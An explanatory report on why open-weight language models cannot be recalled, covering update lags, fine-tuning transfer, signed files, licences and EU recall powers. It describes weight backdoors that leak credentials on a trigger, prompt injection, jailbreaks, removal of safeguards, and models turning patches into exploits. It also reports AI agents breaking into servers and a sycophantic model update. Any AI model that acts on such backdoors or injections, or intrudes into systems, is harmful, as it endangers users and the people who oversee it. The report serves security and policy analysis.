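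The owner of the laptop may not know that the warning applies. A model's name, such as "medical-assistant-small", may give no clue to the original model, and its maker may have renamed it more than once. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, points out that one reviewer may call two models related while another calls them independent, both with defensible reasons. This makes it hard to work out which models a newly found flaw affects.

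Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on its usual tasks. Ordinary use therefore won't necessarily reveal the problem. Later training may also happen to remove a flaw that the original model has. Even a complete record of a model's derivatives would only identify which copies to test.

### Moving fine-tuning to a new version

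A company that has fine-tuned a model has more work to do, because its own changes are in the old weights. The most reliable way to update is to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version. This requires the original examples and enough computing power, and the company may no longer have either, especially if it hired someone else to do the fine-tuning.

A cheaper option is to carry the old changes over by arithmetic. Let B₁ be the old base model, F the company's fine-tuned copy and B₂ the repaired base model. Subtracting B₁ from F leaves only what the fine-tuning changed, and adding this to the new base gives

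F₂ = B₂ + (F − B₁).

SafePatching, the method that combined two sets of safety changes, used the same kind of subtraction. It takes only minutes of computation for a small model and needs no training examples.

A company might fine-tune a model with just two weights, changing them from (5, 1) to (6, 4), a difference of (1, 3). The developer then repairs a flaw in the base model by lowering the first weight from 5 to 3. If the company adds its old difference to the new base, (3, 1), it gets (4, 4). This preserves the fine-tuned change to the second weight but raises the first by 1, undoing half of the repair. If the flaw disappears only when the first weight is below 3.5, the company's model looks up to date but is still vulnerable.

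The sum also requires both versions to have the same layout. Moonshot AI gave K3 a new architecture, so nobody can carry fine-tuning over from K2 in this way. K3.1 Pro is a better candidate because it is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. But Moonshot used substantially more computing power for this further training than it had for K3, and the more the weights have changed, the less reason there is to expect the old fine-tuning to fit.

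LoRA makes the transfer easier to try because it keeps the fine-tuning in a small separate file, which a user can attach to the new base model without any subtraction. But that file was trained to work with the old model's activations, so it can fail for the same reasons.

Repeating the fine-tuning properly does not guarantee a safe result either, because further training can weaken a model's protections, including one the developer has just repaired. The company has to test for the original flaw again on the final model it will run.

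### Old packages around open models

Some evidence of delay comes from the code that developers publish with their models. This code usually depends on packages, which are software that other people wrote and maintain. A configuration file lists the packages and versions to install. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checked these lists in 52 open-source language-model projects against a database of known vulnerabilities.

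Of the 52 projects, 33 had usable lists, and 25 of those, or 75.8 percent, allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. The worst case was Transformers, a popular package for loading and running models. Of the 22 version requirements for it, 18 allowed a vulnerable version. StarCoder, a model for writing programs, required exactly version 4.28.1 of Transformers, which had known flaws. Anyone who followed StarCoder's instructions would install that version, even if safer ones had come out since.

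The headline figure overstates the danger somewhat. Many lists give a range, such as "version 2 or later", and the researchers counted a range as vulnerable if it contained any vulnerable version. Someone who installs from such a list would normally get the newest release, which may be safe. Exact requirements are a stricter test, and 19.8 percent of them were vulnerable, compared with 28.5 percent of ranges. The collection also includes many old models that few people still use, since the projects date from 2021 on average.

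Only 9 of the 52 projects had accepted a change that dealt with a vulnerability. Of these changes, 79 percent updated a package, and half of those updates arrived within 11 days of a safe version's release. Some of the other 43 projects may have updated packages without mentioning security.

These are delays in replacing packages, which is about the easiest part of applying a fix. Four out of five of the security changes added one line and deleted another. A project that has not changed one line in its list of packages is unlikely to have retrained its model, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how long anyone keeps old weights.

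Other obvious figures are not much better evidence. Cyera's estimate of the number of exposed Ollama servers does not show which models they run or how old those models are. A model's download count includes people who tried it once and deleted it, but counts a company only once if it copies one download to a thousand machines. A high count for an old model might come from automated tests that download it every night.

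A better measurement would follow a group of servers over time. Researchers could record which weights each server ran on the day a repaired version came out, then check again after a month and after a year. They would need fingerprints of the files, since names are unreliable, and they would still miss models that people run on private machines. The measurement also would not show whether people who kept the old weights had never heard about the repair, were still testing it or had decided against it.

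In a Capgemini survey cited in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Revolut, a British bank, moved 2,000 of its engineers to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 percent. Companies that switch to save money also take on the updates their old provider used to handle.

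### Kimi K3 and its successor

A new release does little to the copies of an old one, as the two Kimi models show. The British and American government AI testing institutes jointly examined K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, though it was much less capable at this than the leading American models.

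Moonshot took more care with K3.1 Pro, removing cyberattack material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training while keeping general programming skills. The company did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

To measure the effect of the filtering, Moonshot also trained a version without it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, so filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed. K3 had solved only 33.3 percent.

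K3.1 Pro is therefore less dangerous than it might have been, but much better at hacking than K3, the model it replaces. K3 users have a good reason to switch, because the share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4 to 8.3 percent. But a company worried about what an attacker could do with a hijacked assistant might reasonably prefer the older model.

The filtering worked because Moonshot did it before anyone else had the weights. The company can no longer do this to K3. If it decides that 81 percent was still too high, it can filter the next model more strictly, but everyone who downloaded K3.1 Pro will still have the current version.

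Taking a model off its official page would not remove the other copies either. The 96 files of K3 weights in another user's account would still be there. Hugging Face could delete those files too, but not the copies that users have already downloaded.

Both sides in the argument over open weights accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to powerful open-weight models partly because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. In a July 2026 letter supporting open weights, Microsoft and other technology companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that released weights move beyond the original developer's control.

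### Numbers for flaws and records of ancestry

The catalogue entry for the Ollama bug gave users a number to search for and led them to a version with the fix. AVID, a public database of flaws in AI systems, also numbers findings about models. Its record R0170 concerns Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, an older Moonshot model. The program Garak tried to make the model reproduce passages from documents in its training data, and the model passed six of nine tests, according to AVID (2026).

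Three failures in nine tests are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. In another AVID record, R0175, the same model passed all 30 tests of a similar kind, which rules out only a failure rate above about 10 percent. Each record has its own number, even though the second reports no failures, so a security team that counted records would misjudge how many flaws the model has.

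Ollama's users only had to upgrade to get the fix. Users of a model that recites its training data four times in a hundred have no remedy that simple unless the developer has released and tested a version that does so less often. An identifying number still lets people in different companies discuss the same problem and check whether a later model has it. The number is much more useful if someone keeps adding results for newer versions and popular derivatives.

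For this to work, people need to know which models descend from which. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution defines two models as related based on whether the weights of one derive from the weights of the other. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), recommends that companies track where their models come from.

Companies already keep inventories of this kind for ordinary software, partly to find every program that contains a faulty package. Anchore's *Open source AI models* claims that most of these inventories leave out models. Anchore has an interest in saying so, since it sells tools for making inventories, but the claim is plausible because the standard command for loading a model doesn't specify a version. An inventory that recorded the exact revision and its ancestors could alert the owner of the medical assistant as soon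 as someone reported a flaw in the model it came from.

### Signed files

Pressing people to update quickly is also risky, because an attacker can pass off a doctored model as the repaired one. Help Net Security reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When they ran it as a programming assistant, the trigger caused it to reveal a project's passwords and keys. Separately, researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's weights.

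Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check where a file came from before they test how it behaves. The usual tool is a cryptographic signature. The developer's software computes a short fingerprint of the whole file, then uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The user's software computes the fingerprint of the downloaded file and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

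Under the guidance, companies should record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. This is sensible, though it may apply to a large share of the models people download. Compressing a model changes nearly every byte, so the original signature no longer matches. The person who compressed it can add their own signature, but this proves only who made the copy, and users may know nothing about that person.

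A signature also cannot show that a model is up to date. K3's files would still match a valid signature after the release of K3.1 Pro. A developer could sign a short, dated list of current and withdrawn versions, which a user's software could check at startup. This would tell users about a fix with little effort, but only if their machines go online and their software checks the list. Users would still have to download and test the new version themselves.

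### Updating the protection first

Microsoft and NVIDIA do not expect updates to a model's weights to keep up with new attacks. Their guidance recommends extra controls that a company can change quickly, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on who can use the model and how often, and human supervision. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, the company can update a filter within a day or so, as Sangfor does with its classifier, and replace the model when a better version has passed its tests.

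For a bank or a hospital with a security department, this is probably the best available option. But somebody still has to install each new version of the filter, so the user-update problem remains. The delay should be shorter, because a filter is far smaller than K3 and easier to test. People who run a model at home are less likely to have a filter, and the guidance is written for companies.

The two firms have since started to supply tools as well as advice. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the release combines shared tests with further training aimed at the weaknesses those tests find. A related public index compares models on both harmful and legitimate requests, which should show when a fix makes a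 model refuse too much.

Shared tests could shorten the slowest part of an update. If the developer or an independent tester has already run the common tests on a new version, a company needs to add only the cases specific to its business. A company with a fine-tuned or compressed copy would have to rerun the common tests on that copy, but would not have to design them.

### Licences and locked weights

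A developer could also try to make updating a condition of use. Licences for open models vary widely, as The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes, and a developer that writes its own can include almost any term. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and doesn't require them to install a newer version or stop using an old one. The licence also provides the model "as is", without any warranty, so users have no promise of a repair.

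The licence gives Moonshot some influence over large hosting companies. A business that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. Moonshot could presumably use those agreements to require hosts to install updates. One host may serve thousands of customers, so a few agreements could cover many users. Companies that run K3 only for their own staff don't need such an agreement.

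A general duty to update would be much harder to enforce. The developer cannot see who has a copy or which version they run, and courts may be unable to reach users abroad. A strict duty might also be unwise, because users would have to accept every regression in a new release. K3's users would have had to move to a model that is better at hacking. A fairer duty would require users to install a repair for one named flaw, or protect against it another way, within a set time. This narrower duty would mostly influence companies that already have staff who review licences.

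A developer can keep technical control of a model by never handing over readable weights. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside protected hardware, has released a standard for doing this called the Weight Custody Manifest, described in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The customer receives an encrypted file. To open it, the customer's machine requests a one-time challenge from a key server and responds with evidence, signed by its processor, of what software it is running. The server checks this evidence against the developer's conditions and releases a key that only that machine can use. If the conditions change, the developer can withdraw access.

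A developer could use this to retire a flawed version by refusing to issue keys for it after a certain date. OPAQUE has run the exchange on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public version runs as an ordinary program with made-up evidence, so it tests only the logic and not the hardware. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can produce evidence that looks genuine, and researchers have shown that physical attacks on such chips are possible.

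Such a model would no longer be open-weight, since people could not download it and run it wherever they liked. The standard is better suited to a company that wants to install a closed model on a customer's machines without losing control of it. The standard would not help with K3, because people already have the weights in readable form.

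## Are open-weight models less secure because they cannot be recalled?

Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on whether the people who hold those copies want its flaws fixed.

### Fixes people want and fixes they don't

In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA made a similar distinction in *Public Safety*, part of a report on open weights. The agency explained that harm from a vulnerability the model's operator doesn't want is easier to prevent than harm the operator intends.

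A fix for prompt injection mostly protects the person who installs it. Suppose 10,000 people use the same open-weight model as an email assistant, and an attacker sends each of them an email containing a malicious instruction that the model always follows. The developer releases a version that ignores the instruction, and 90 percent of users install it. The same attack now succeeds only against the 1,000 people who didn't.

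The actual reduction could be smaller. If the new version stops 80 percent of such attacks, exposure falls by 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8). If the 1,000 people who didn't update receive half of all the attacks, even a perfect fix reduces exposure by only 50 percent. Each additional person who updates is still safer.

Suppose a model will explain how to make a poison, and 90 percent of copies get a fix. The danger remains as long as one willing attacker has an old copy, and anyone who wants the instructions can keep one or get one from somebody else, since files are easy to copy. Even if would-be poisoners updated as often as everyone else, a group of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of holding at least one old copy (1 − 0.9²⁰). In practice they choose whether to update, so the chance is close to 100 percent.

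An update can still reduce milder misuse, such as writing abusive messages, because the harm depends on how many people do it, and many of them will use whatever version their software downloads. An update does less to prevent a poisoning, which takes only one determined person with the old version.

A model can do well on one kind of flaw and badly on the other. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It appeared harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software. Resistance to hijacking benefits a company that runs GLM-5.2 as an assistant, while weak safeguards mostly endanger other people.

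A hijacked assistant may send malicious messages to its owner's contacts, so the owner bears only part of the harm from leaving it unrepaired. When a shop uses an open-weight model to answer customers, the attacker may be a customer, but the shop controls the copy and probably wants the fix. The same is true of a provider that serves a model through an API.

### How far the comparison with ordinary software holds

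With ordinary software, the flawed copy that an attacker exploits is usually on the victim's machine. The WannaCry attackers needed hospitals to be running unpatched copies of Windows, and gained nothing from keeping one themselves. Prompt injection works in much the same way, so the usual advice to warn people, make the fix easy to install and move quickly applies here too.

Updates need to be installed quickly because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could similarly use a repaired language model to find weaknesses in copies that nobody has updated.

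When someone misuses an open-weight model, the flawed copy is on the attacker's machine, so the model is more like a hacking tool than a vulnerable browser. Such tools are already free online. NTIA cites Metasploit, which defenders also use to imitate attackers. Nobody can recall Metasploit either, so defenders fix the software it attacks. The lasting harm from such a tool depends on how well people can protect its targets.

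But a ready-made attack stops working once its target is patched, whereas an attacker can use a model to look for new flaws, including in software written after the model's release. Some targets are also much harder to protect than software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in a July 2026 post on the company's website that capable models could speed up the creation of biological weapons, while a defence against them would take years even in the best case. This is a forecast, and NTIA points out that designing a pathogen may not be the hardest step, because an attacker would still need expertise and laboratory equipment to make it.

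### The case that irrevocability raises risk

Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. NTIA had also concluded in 2024 that reversing a release was not feasible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already altered thousands of text models to disable their safeguards.

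Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

A provider that runs every copy of a model can also notice misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported their accounts. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

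However, central control often fails to prevent misuse. Lawfare describes one hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, against at least 14 companies. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attackers may also steal a closed model's weights, and a stolen copy would be just as hard to recall as a downloaded one. Still, a provider that controls its model can close a hacker's account and train a classifier on newly found jailbreaks, which can make the next attack harder even though it doesn't undo the damage.

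The extra risk from an open release also depends on what attackers could use instead. NTIA considered this extra risk unclear in 2024, when it believed no model gave more help with making weapons than sources already on the internet. Models are far more capable now, so closed models are the better comparison. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

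Keeping a hacking ability behind an API therefore seems to delay its appearance in open-weight models by about half a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed AI systems were safe, a lead of this length would limit the danger of open-weight systems trying to seize power, because there would be time to prepare. The essay treats misuse by people as the more troubling risk.

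Being unable to recall a model matters most when it is the most capable open-weight model so far, because its release increases what anyone can do without supervision. Recalling an older model would achieve much less once a better one is freely available. If every copy of K3 disappeared, attackers could use K3.1 Pro, which is much better at hacking.

Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, made a bolder objection in autumn 2026: the world would have been more or less fine, he argued, if Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking skills, had accidentally become open-weight in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and little seemed to have changed in the month after its weights came out.

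A wave of critical software vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software.

Lambert's evidence is much more relevant to hacking than to rare catastrophes. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, two months without a catastrophe rule out only an average rate above about 1.5 a month, so the risk could still be one that almost anyone would consider unacceptable.

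### The case for openness

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on July 24, had more than 270 signatories by August 3. The signatories concede the loss of control and the difficulty of tracing modified versions, but argue that openness can make AI safer in other ways. Both sides have commercial interests in this debate. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while the signatories include companies that sell chips and hosting to people who run open ones.

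The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which many teams can inspect and improve. Outsiders do study open-weight models. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used such models in ways that required access to the weights. Chen and colleagues' prefix against prompt injection came from this kind of research.

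Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* divides software security into detection, verification, coordination and the spread of patches, and argues that open communities can share these tasks. With language models, openness seems to help mainly with detection and verification. An outsider who spots a faulty loop in open-source code can correct it, but the weights behind a jailbreak are as entangled for an outsider as for the developer.

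The developer may not respond either. Mindgard, a security company, jailbroke one of Moonshot's Kimi models and told Moonshot, but had not heard back when CBS News published its article. Another team could try to build a fix, but would then have to persuade the model's users to install it. Amodei doubts the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks they are at least as likely to make it harder.

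Users of open-weight models can sometimes act without waiting for a vendor. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, its staff first tried to use hosted models to analyse the records of the attack. The records contained real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face, quoted by Willison, says the safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from an attacker. The staff switched to their own copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened. According to CBS News, the intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents.

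This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency, but attackers can use GLM-5.2 too. Some closed-model providers loosen restrictions for approved defenders, which would have solved the same problem. But a company that hasn't arranged this access before an attack may not get it in time, while a model on its own servers is ready to use.

Stable versions are another advantage of open weights. *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (Provos, 2026) argues that users can inspect an open-weight model, modify it, keep one version forever and run it where no outside order can reach it. Provos, a security researcher, wrote it just after the Fable 5 suspension and the discovery of that model's hidden safeguard. He had avoided using Fable 5 on code where a subtly worse answer would matter, though he could not show that the safeguard had ever affected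 his work.

A fixed version protects users from unwanted changes by the vendor, but not from attackers, who keep improving while the model stays the same. If the model has a prompt-injection flaw, the flaw remains for as long as a company uses that version.

The Fable 5 suspension also supports the letter's claim that closed services are single points of failure. One government order cut off every customer, while people running downloaded models could keep using them. Businesses can reduce this risk by preparing to switch to another provider. Open-weight models have a related weakness, because all unmodified copies of a model share the same flaws. An attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others, and nobody can repair them all at once.

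The case for openness is strongest for flaws that endanger the people running the model. A bank with a good security team may be safer with a model it can inspect and control than with an API that changes without warning, though a hobbyist who never updates is probably safer with the API. For misuse, the case for openness depends on defenders gaining at least as much from open models as attackers do. That is plausible for software, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but much more doubtful for biology.

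### What a legal recall could do

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider first. If the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and sent its first information requests later that month. In some of them, it asked how providers monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The developer of an open-weight model would find that hard to answer because it cannot see what most users do.

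After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

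It is unclear what recalling a downloadable file would mean. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall for AI systems but not for models. It defines recalling a system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. If the same meaning applies to models, a developer might comply by taking reasonable steps, even if many copies stayed in use. The definition also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

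Article 93 applies only to providers, who cannot disable copies on other people's machines. The Act also covers developers outside Europe, who must appoint a representative there, and its open-source exemption does not apply to the most capable models. But CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the files can still cross the border. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of how little a representative can do when weights spread from copy to copy.

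Other legal tools have similar limits. US export controls removed Fable 5 from use because Anthropic controlled access to it. NTIA cites cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, made companies delete models, but a company can delete only the copies it holds. A licence can forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

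Withdrawing an open-weight model can still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* advises that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that releasing a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. But a popular model can spread widely before it is withdrawn. gpt-oss-120b is downloaded 3 million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day. At that rate, a model withdrawn one week after release would already have been downloaded about 700,000 times. Many of these may be repeat downloads by automated systems, but a single download is enough to give an attacker a copy.

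Withdrawing an open-weight model would help most when the flaw endangers the model's operators. Commercial hosts would probably switch the model off, companies would have a strong reason to replace it, and fewer new users would install it by mistake. But people who wanted to misuse the model could keep their copies or look for one elsewhere.

### Acting before release

Amodei favours testing models before release, when a developer can still change or withhold them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He accepts that this would have to include China to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. He opposes a ban on open weights. He thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American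 businesses. He also points to research on modular training, such as GRAM.

Testers of an open-weight model have to consider how people might modify it. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access so they can estimate the worst harm a deliberately modified version could do. It also suggests releasing models in stages, with the developer watching how people use each limited version before publishing the weights.

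Z.ai took a small step in this direction with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company warned the model was highly capable of finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Whatever Z.ai had changed, Epoch AI's researchers could still use GLM-5.3 to build their Firefox attacks in October.
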